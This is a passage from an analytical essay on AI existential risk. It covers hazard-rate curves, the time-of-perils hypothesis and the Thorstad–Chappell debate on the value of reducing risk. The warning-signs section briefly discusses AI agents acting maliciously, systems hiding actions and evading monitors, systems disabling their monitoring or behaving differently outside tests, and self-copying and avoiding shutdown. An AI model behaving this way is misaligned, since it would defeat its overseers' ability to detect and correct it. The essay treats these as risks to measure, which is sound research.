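The groups disagreed mainly about when these outcomes would happen. The concerned group expected most of the danger before 2100, so its hazard rate starts high and then falls. The sceptics spread the danger more evenly over the thousand years, so their rate is much lower but closer to constant. A sceptic could say that the low-rate standard is already met but doubt that the falling-rate standard ever will be. Someone in the concerned group could say that the rate is still too high to meet the low-rate standard but expect it to fall enough to meet the other.

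The sceptics expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future around 2450, while the concerned group expected this around 2045. If the sceptics are right, reaching 2100 unharmed could be misleading, because the world would not yet have gone through the change that matters most for judging the risk.

### The shape of the curve

Extending a forecast into the distant future requires fitting a curve to it, and the choice of curve can affect the result more than the forecast does. Suppose everyone agreed on a 3 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. At least three curves fit that forecast but give different chances over a thousand years. If the hazard rate is constant, the chance is about 34 per cent. If the rate halves every 20 years, the chance is just over 3 per cent. If the rate starts near zero and rises steadily, catastrophe is almost certain.

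Alfredo Sepulveda-Jimenez (2026) tested this more thoroughly, using three models to ask how likely civilisation is to suffer an unrecoverable collapse within a thousand years. The first describes a time of perils. In the second, civilisation moves by chance between several conditions, each with its own risks. In the third, the hazard depends on how quickly technology becomes more powerful and how well governments keep up with it. All three use Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' limit on natural extinction and the tournament's forecasts of extinction by 2100.

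The median risk over a thousand years ranges from about 1 per cent, in a version where people have solved alignment, to about 49 per cent, in a version of the third model. These are equivalent to constant yearly rates of about 1 in 99,500 and 1 in 1,500. The gap between the models is larger than the uncertainty within any one of them. Sepulveda-Jimenez therefore concludes that a single figure for long-run existential risk reflects the modeller's assumptions more than it reflects the world.

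The forecasters estimated the chance of extinction by 2100, but the models deal with unrecoverable collapse. Once the analysis allows for doubt about how the two relate, the forecasts barely change the results. More surveys of the same kind would probably not help much. The natural extinction rate was the only input that came from observation.

Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, find a similar spread in a different kind of model. They simulated ten possible futures over a thousand years, in which civilisation can collapse and recover. Civilisation is technologically active for between 38 and 100 per cent of its lifespan, depending on the future. How quickly people use up resources and how much survives a collapse consistently made the most difference. Because people can recover from these collapses, the results do not give an existential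 hazard rate. They do suggest that what people have left to rebuild with is important, and a forecast of the yearly chance of disaster leaves that out.

Some curves may still be more believable than others, but an official who relies on one needs a reason for choosing it, such as evidence that defences are improving faster than attacks. A good fit to past forecasts doesn't justify the choice, because the rival curves fit them too.

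### Smaller failures as warning signs

Engineers study near misses when they cannot wait for a disaster to learn from. AI systems fail in small ways far more often than they could cause a catastrophe, so changes in the number of small failures can show up within a few years. In 2026, for example, Axios reported that AI agents had recently acted autonomously and maliciously, and compared them to the rogue agents that some people fear could cause a catastrophe.

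The connection between such incidents and the existential hazard is

hazard rate = incidents per year × chance that an incident becomes an existential catastrophe.

A falling count of serious incidents doesn't show that the risk of catastrophe is falling, because nobody can measure the chance that an incident ends in catastrophe, and that chance may rise as AI becomes more capable. Suppose serious incidents fall from 100 to 50 a year, while the chance that any one of them ends in catastrophe rises from one in a million to one in 100,000. The record would show an improvement, but the annual risk of catastrophe would have risen fivefold, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2,000.

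A count of incidents can also fall because people notice fewer of them. If monitors catch 80 per cent of incidents one year and 40 per cent the next, the recorded number halves even if just as many occur. According to Axios, AI would need to get better at hiding its actions and evading oversight, among other abilities, before it could cause a loss of control. Those two improvements would make AI more dangerous and also reduce the number of recorded incidents. Assessors can check whether detection has worsened by staging failures and measuring what share the monitors catch, though staged failures may be easier to spot than real ones.

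The count can mislead in the other direction too. Incidents may become more common just because people use more AI. If the number of agents grows tenfold and incidents only double, each agent has become five times less likely to cause one. That is good evidence that developers are learning to control their systems. But the total danger to the world has still doubled if each incident is as dangerous as before.

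One advantage of laboratory tests is that developers can run thousands of them. By the rule of three, 30,000 tests in which a system never tries to disable its monitoring would show that it tries less than once in 10,000 opportunities. If the system had a million opportunities a day in ordinary use, it could still try nearly 100 times a day. The limit also assumes that the system behaves the same way outside tests, which a system with hidden goals might not do.

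For these reasons, even a very informative warning sign might not settle much. The sceptics and the concerned group looked for a question, to be answered by 2030, that would bring their views on AI closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated that the answer would on average narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants by only about 5 per cent, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. This is partly because the concerned participants cared most about progress in alignment, while the sceptics wanted to see lethal technologies or AI systems actually seeking power.

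A long decline in incidents would still be valuable evidence if people used more AI every year, the systems grew more capable and the monitors remained reliable. It would show that people's control over AI had kept up with its abilities so far, but not that the next system, with abilities nobody has had to control before, would be equally safe.

### Sorting the evidence

To apply the low-rate standard, an official first needs evidence that no dangerous step is about to happen, since a pause before the next step can look like lasting safety. The best evidence about the remaining hazard would come from lifting restrictions in stages. A government could allow one stronger class of system, or one additional use, and see whether serious incidents stayed rare while independent assessors tested the monitoring. Each stage should be reversible in case the results are bad.

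Forecasts can add to this evidence if forecasters estimate the chance of an existential catastrophe in each period, given that none has happened before then and that the restrictions are gone. The official should count the forecasters whose rate exceeds the permitted one instead of relying on an average. Agreement between people who began with opposing views would be stronger evidence than a low median.

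Showing that a rate keeps falling requires evidence about the pace of decline as well as the level. Suppose there are 1,000 serious incidents in the first year. If they fall by 20 per cent every year, there will be 512 in the fourth year. If each percentage cut is only four-fifths of the one before, as in the earlier example where the risk of war levels off, there will be about 586. The difference of 74 is more than three times the normal chance variation in a count of that size, so three years of improvement could distinguish the two paths. With only ten incidents in the first year, the expected counts in the fourth would be about five and six, which are too close to tell apart.

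But the curve might level off later, and a fall from 1,000 incidents to ten does not show whether the number will stop falling at one. To rule that out, the official needs to know what is causing the decline and whether it can continue. The case for a continuing decline is stronger if it has already lasted through several generations of AI and periods of intense competition, because those conditions are the most likely to end it.

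A few decades without a catastrophe, and falling risk estimates based on them, are little evidence that the annual rate is low or that it will keep falling. The same is true of a drop in incidents during a halt, or compliance with a monthly cap. A low forecast for 2100 may mean that the forecaster expects the dangerous systems to arrive after that date.

Bad news is easier to interpret. If someone claims that incidents are falling by 20 per cent a year, a count of 1,000 should drop to about 330 after five years. If monitors of the same quality instead find 600, the claim is wrong, and the official can keep the restrictions in place without waiting to find out why.

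## What the answer does to the value of reducing risk now

People deciding how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe need a view about what comes after the dangerous period. Preventing the catastrophe may gain humanity millions of years if it is safe afterwards, but only a little time if another catastrophe is likely to follow soon. Thorstad uses two simple models to show how much the value of prevention depends on this later risk.

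### If the risk never changes

The first, the Simple Model, comes from Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. It assumes that every century of human life has the same value v, and that humanity faces the same existential risk r in every century. It also treats every existential catastrophe as extinction, so nothing of value follows one. The expected value of the future is then

v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + ...] = v × (1 − r)/r.

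At a risk of 20 per cent a century, which Thorstad uses to represent pessimists, the whole future is worth as much as four centuries. At 0.1 per cent, it is worth as much as 999 centuries.

Suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction f and leave every later century as it was. Their chance of getting through this century rises by f × r. If they get through, they have had this century, worth v, and can expect a future worth v × (1 − r)/r, which together come to v/r. The gain is therefore

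f × r × v/r = f × v.

Halving this century's risk is worth half a century whether the risk starts at 20 per cent or 2 per cent. At 20 per cent, halving it adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a future worth five centuries. At 2 per cent, it adds 1 percentage point to the chance of a future worth fifty centuries.

In the Simple Model, even removing this century's risk completely is worth only as much as one century. Thorstad therefore concludes that the model does not support what he calls the astronomical value thesis, the claim that the best ways of reducing existential risk today have astronomical value. Cutting the risk by one trillionth would be worth a trillionth of a century. With eight billion people alive, that is about ten months of one person's life, and he suggests that lifting several people out of poverty may do more good. But a 10 per cent cut would still be worth a tenth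 of a century for everyone on Earth. In *High risk, low reward* he accepts that reducing existential risk could be quite valuable, and that the benefits to people now alive may be enough to justify some of this work.

If people can remove only a fixed number of percentage points of risk, doing so is worth less when the risk is higher. Removing one point is worth a twentieth of a century when the risk is 20 per cent a century and half a century when it is 2 per cent, because the expected future it protects is ten times as long. A risk of 20 per cent a century also reduces the value of the future in the same way as a discount rate of about 0.22 per cent a year, without assuming that later people matter less.

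Later centuries may be worth more than this one because more people live in them or because they live better. With a risk of 20 per cent, a 10 per cent cut is worth 0.5v if the value of a century grows in proportion to time, 4.5v if it grows with the square of time, and about 60v if it grows with the cube, as it might while people settled space in every direction. With a risk of 0.2 per cent and growth with the square of time, the same cut is worth about 50,000v. Growth can therefore make reducing risk very valuable, but mainly for people who think the risk is already low.

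Exponential growth is an exception. At a risk of 20 per cent a century, the expected value of the future has no limit if each century is worth at least 25 per cent more than the last, which takes growth of only 0.22 per cent a year. But the growth has to continue forever, which Thorstad finds implausible. He calculates that if average income kept growing at 2.1 per cent a year, it would exceed 10¹⁰⁰ dollars within 110 centuries.

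### If the danger is short

Thorstad's second model describes a time of perils. Humanity faces N dangerous centuries with a risk of r in each, and after that the risk drops to a lower level s and stays there. The gain from cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is

f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N−1) × F,

where F is the value of the safe future, v × (1 − s)/s. The first part is the gain during the dangerous centuries, which is never more than f × v. The second part is the extra chance of surviving this century, multiplied by the chance of surviving the other dangerous ones and by the value of what follows.

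If existential risk is 20 per cent per century for two centuries, cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20 to 18 per cent, adds 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 1.6 percentage points, to humanity's chance of reaching safety. If the later risk is one in a million per century, the safe future is worth about a million centuries, and the cut is worth about 16,000v, where v is the value of one century. If the later risk is 1 per cent per century, the safe future is worth 99 centuries, and the same cut is worth about 1.6v.

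| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 27v | 3v | 0.1v |
| One in a million | 16,000v | 2,700v | 290v | 0.5v |

Thorstad concludes from results like these that the cut in risk has astronomical value only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. With fifty dangerous centuries, humanity has less than one chance in 50,000 of surviving the other forty-nine, so even an extremely safe future adds little. He compares this to a person with a 20 per cent chance of dying each day, who should spend a great deal on staying alive if the danger lasts for a weekend. If it lasts for a year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left.

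A transition to advanced AI that takes months or decades would easily be short enough. The other condition, a low enough later risk, is much harder to meet. In Plateau, the world whose yearly risk settles at one in a hundred thousand, the later risk is about 0.1 per cent per century, which gives 16v. Getting 16,000v would require a later risk a thousand times lower.

The later risk also has to include every cause of catastrophe. If natural risks stayed at Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' upper bound of one in 870,000 a year, the total could not fall below about one in 8,700 per century, which would limit the gain to about 140v. If the danger from AI vanished after two centuries but other human-made dangers continued at 5 per cent per century, the gain would be only about 0.3v. Meeting either standard for AI risk would therefore not be enough to give the cut astronomical value.

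Thorstad claims more broadly that high estimates of present risk tend to weaken the case for reducing it. That holds when the dangerous period is long, but when it is short, high estimates tend to strengthen the case. The table below compares a pessimist with someone who thinks the present risk is ten times lower, assuming a later risk of one in a million.

| Risk in each dangerous century | 2 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
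|---|---|---|
| 2% | about 2,000v | about 740v |
| 20% | about 16,000v | about 0.5v |

If the danger lasts two centuries, a higher risk gives people more to prevent and still leaves them a good chance of reaching safety, but if it lasts fifty centuries, a higher risk makes reaching safety almost impossible. As a rough rule, a higher risk makes a proportional cut more valuable as long as r is below 1/N. So a pessimist who expects one brief, dangerous transition has more reason than an optimist to work on reducing the risk, provided the world afterwards is very safe.

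### If the later risk keeps falling

Some of Thorstad's critics have asked what happens if the later risk keeps falling instead of staying constant. If that risk meets the falling-rate standard, the expected number of future centuries is infinite, and so is the value of any cut in the present risk.

Infinite values are little help in setting priorities, because a project that removed half of this century's risk and one that removed a billionth of it would both have infinite value. *High risk, low reward* mentions three further reasons for caution. The part of the universe people could ever reach may hold only finite value. Chasing tiny chances of infinite gain may lead to absurd decisions. Philosophers also have not settled how to make decisions when infinite values are at stake.

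The values become finite again if we count only up to a fixed time horizon. The next table does this with the same two dangerous centuries and 10 per cent cut. The falling path is Ord's, in which the risk starts at 1 per cent per century and falls by a tenth each century.

| Risk after the dangerous centuries | 1,000 years | 1 million years | 1 billion years | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% per century, constant | 0.2v | 1.6v | 1.6v | 1.6v |
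| One in a million per century, constant | 0.2v | 160v | 16,000v | 16,000v |
| 1% per century, falling by a tenth each century | 0.2v | 145v | 145,000v | no bound |

Over a thousand years, cutting risk now is worth about the same on all three paths. Over a million years, the cut is worth about a hundred times as much on either of the safer paths as under a constant 1 per cent risk, and slightly more under the very low constant risk than under the falling one. It matters greatly that the risk keeps falling only over much longer periods.

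### Whether a small chance is enough

These values are calculated as if we knew which path humanity is on. The philosopher Richard Chappell (2025) argues in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* that a small chance of a very safe future is enough to give risk reduction astronomical value. Suppose someone is 99 per cent confident that the risk will stay at 20 per cent forever, in which case a 10 per cent cut is worth 0.1v. They give a 1 per cent chance to two dangerous centuries followed by a risk of one in a million, in which case the same cut is worth 16,000v. The expected value of the cut is about 160v, nearly all of it from the unlikely case.

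Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis probably false in his 2022 working paper and finds the arguments for it inconclusive in the later article. Chappell points out that neither verdict is enough to show that reducing risk now has low expected value. For that, Thorstad would have to show that a short period of danger followed by lasting safety is vanishingly unlikely.

A commenter on *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* objected that this only moves the overconfidence elsewhere, because anyone who thinks a very long future has a real chance must also believe that the risk in distant centuries is absurdly small. For example, if the risk is one in a thousand in the fiftieth century and then halves every century, it is about one in 10¹⁸ by the hundredth.

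The reader later withdrew the objection after realising that the risk can fall much more slowly. Suppose the risk in the Nth century is 1/N for people who have survived that long. That does not seem overconfident, since surviving many centuries is evidence that the risk is low. The chance that humanity survives N centuries is then roughly proportional to 1/N, and the chance that it does so and dies out in the next century is roughly proportional to 1/N². A history of N centuries is worth about N times v, so each possible length adds about v/N to the expected value. The sum of these amounts grows without limit.

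On this path, catastrophe is certain to happen eventually, so the world fails the falling-rate standard. The expected value is still infinite, because a few extremely long futures outweigh all the short ones. An enormous expected value is therefore not evidence that the danger will ever be over.

The reason the estimate falls also matters. Suppose someone gives even odds to two worlds, one with a risk of 20 per cent in every century and one with a risk of one in a million in every century. The Simple Model applies in both worlds, so cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.1v in each and 0.1v overall. Multiplying a tenth of the average risk this century (about 10 per cent) by the average value of the future (about 500,000v) gives about 5,000v, which is wrong because it combines the danger of one world with the long future of the other.

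If the annual risk is constant, uncertainty about how high it is therefore doesn't make reducing risk now astronomically valuable, even if that uncertainty makes the expected future very long. Chappell's argument requires some credence that the world is dangerous now but will be very safe later.

Thorstad replied in *Epistemics (Part 10)* on his blog, Reflective Altruism. He calls the argument the "nontrivial probability gambit" because its proponents assign a doubtful claim a modest probability and then treat that probability as enough to make the case. He thinks a strong and initially implausible claim needs extensive argument before anyone gives it even a 1 per cent probability. As a parody, he imagines a "time of carols", a terrible future in which people have to listen to carols. If every claim deserved a 1 per cent probability until somebody disproved it, horrors like this could cancel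 out the value of the hoped-for safe future.

Chappell allowed that the chances of making the long-term future better and worse might cancel out, but he sees many ways to improve it without a comparable risk of making it worse. He also accepts that people may sincerely give a claim a near-zero probability, as he does when a stranger promises an astronomical reward for a small payment. He finds a lasting drop in risk far more credible than such a promise.

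Thorstad has also accepted that even a one-in-a-million chance of a short danger followed by lasting safety could make reducing risk now astronomically valuable on many assumptions. But he treats that low probability as one of several reasons to lower the estimate. A longtermist might first think that the best work on the far future does 10¹⁵ times as much good as the best work for people now alive. A one-in-100,000 chance of lasting safety reduces that advantage to 10¹⁰. Doubts about the moral theory, and about whether the future will be good at all, reduce it further.

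He adds that a small chance of a drop in risk does little to raise the value of reducing risk now if the drop doesn't last. Suppose the risk falls to one in a million per century after two dangerous centuries, but returns to 20 per cent for one century in every twenty. The expected future after the drop is then 99 centuries, the same as with a constant 1 per cent risk. A 10 per cent cut in risk now is therefore worth 1.6v, instead of the 16,000v it would be worth if the risk stayed at one in a million. An observer in one of the low-risk centuries could easily think that the time of perils had ended.

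Chappell is right that the stakes could still be high even if the hypothesis is unproven or improbable, but the 1 per cent figure needs a justification, as Thorstad argues. Most of the disagreement is therefore about what probability to assign to a lasting drop in risk.

### How surprising a temporary peak would be

The time of perils hypothesis says that a risk that has recently risen will soon drop almost to nothing and stay there forever. Few quantities in nature behave like that, so without a specific argument for the hypothesis, Thorstad would give it a probability below one in a million, and perhaps below one in a billion. At one in a million, the chance that the cut is worth 16,000v adds only 0.016v to its expected value, less than the 0.1v it would have without that chance.

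Some of his critics reply that the surprising part is the rise in risk, which every pessimist already accepts. Humanity's long history suggests that the risk used to be low. If it is now high, it will either stay high or fall again, and it is not obvious why a fall should be much less likely. Dangers to individuals often pass quickly. Someone who survives a gunshot or an infection may soon be about as safe as before, and hardly anyone lives for long with a one in five chance of dying each day.

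Other readers pointed out that the risk could keep rising, wander at random, or go up and down repeatedly. If large changes are rare, the high level is likely to last. A return to low risk is also not enough, because Thorstad's argument concerns a danger that ends soon and leaves a very low risk behind. One critic who had defended the temporary peak conceded that he had overlooked repeated rises and falls, but he still thought that such general considerations could justify only about 90 to 99.9 per cent confidence against the hypothesis. That leaves a probability of 0.1 to 10 per cent, which makes the cut worth between 16v and 1,600v in the main example.

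The comparison with personal dangers gives reason to expect that risk will return to its earlier level, but not that it will fall far below it. A patient who recovers does not face a much lower risk of death than before the illness. If humanity returned only to the upper bound on natural risk, the gain would be about 140v, and a 1 per cent chance of that gain would be worth 1.4v.

General patterns are weak evidence either way, because most of the present danger comes from particular technologies. For AI, the probability should depend on mechanisms such as better defences or a reliable AI protector, though Thorstad sets the protector aside. *Extinction risk and longtermism* gives a subjective 5 or 10 per cent chance of long-term survival. With that chance and a later risk of one in a million per century, the cut would have an expected value of 800v to 1,600v.

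### Choosing what to work on

Some work makes the transition to advanced AI less dangerous, while other work lowers the risk that remains afterwards. Under the low-rate standard, the choice between them depends largely on the time horizon. Suppose the transition carries a 10 per cent risk and a constant hazard of 0.01 per cent a year follows it. Cutting the transition risk by a tenth raises the chance of surviving to any later date by about 1.1 per cent in relative terms. Cutting the later hazard by a tenth raises the chance of surviving the next century by only 0.1 per cent on the same measure. The two cuts are equally good over about 1,100 years, and cutting the later hazard is better over longer periods. In Plateau, where the later hazard is ten times lower, they are equally good over about 11,000 years.

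The comparison assumes that the later cut lasts. In the Simple Model, removing all risk for N centuries is worth only N times v. Reducing the risk by a fraction f in every future century is worth

f/(1 − f) × v/r.

At a risk of 20 per cent, a permanent 10 per cent cut in risk is worth only about 0.6v, and a permanent 90 per cent cut is worth 45v. At a risk of 0.1 per cent, a permanent 10 per cent cut is worth 111v, more than a thousand times as much as the same cut for one century. But Thorstad doubts that institutions founded today, or their successors, will still exist in millions of years.

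Under the falling-rate standard, the chance of lasting survival matters most. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance of getting through the transition and then a 20 per cent chance of a lasting decline in the annual risk. Ignoring the risk that remains during the decline, the chance of lasting survival is 18 per cent. Adding one percentage point to the chance of getting through the transition raises it to 18.2 per cent, while adding one point to the chance of a lasting decline raises it to 18.9 per cent. If the chances were 50 and 90 per cent instead, adding the point to the transition would help more. When a percentage point takes the same effort in either place, effort does more good on whichever is less likely to succeed.

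The order of the work may matter, however. Nobody can reduce the risk of the transition after it has happened, while later generations may be better at keeping the hazard down. That favours working on the transition first, except where choices made during it will be hard to reverse. The design of a permanent AI protector, for example, could determine the level of the later hazard for a very long time.

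The models can also be used to value what people learn during a halt on AI. Suppose the transition would take one century and carry a 20 per cent risk, and the risk afterwards would be one in a million per century. A halt that postponed the transition for a perfectly safe century, and changed nothing else, would add one century to humanity's expected future. If people also used the halt to learn how to cut the transition's risk from 20 to 18 per cent, that would add about 20,000 more expected centuries.

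Priorities should change again after the transition. If the remaining risk is constant at one in a million per century, cutting it by 10 per cent for one century is worth only 0.1v. Donors who had paid for emergency work could reasonably move their money to poverty or disease, unless they saw a way to lower the rate permanently. A permanent 10 per cent cut would be worth about 111,000v. On Ord's falling path, with a horizon of a billion years, a 10 per cent cut in the first century after the transition is still worth about 9,000v, and the same cut fifty centuries later is worth about 50v. On that path, people should reduce their efforts gradually as the risk falls, instead of stopping when the emergency ends.
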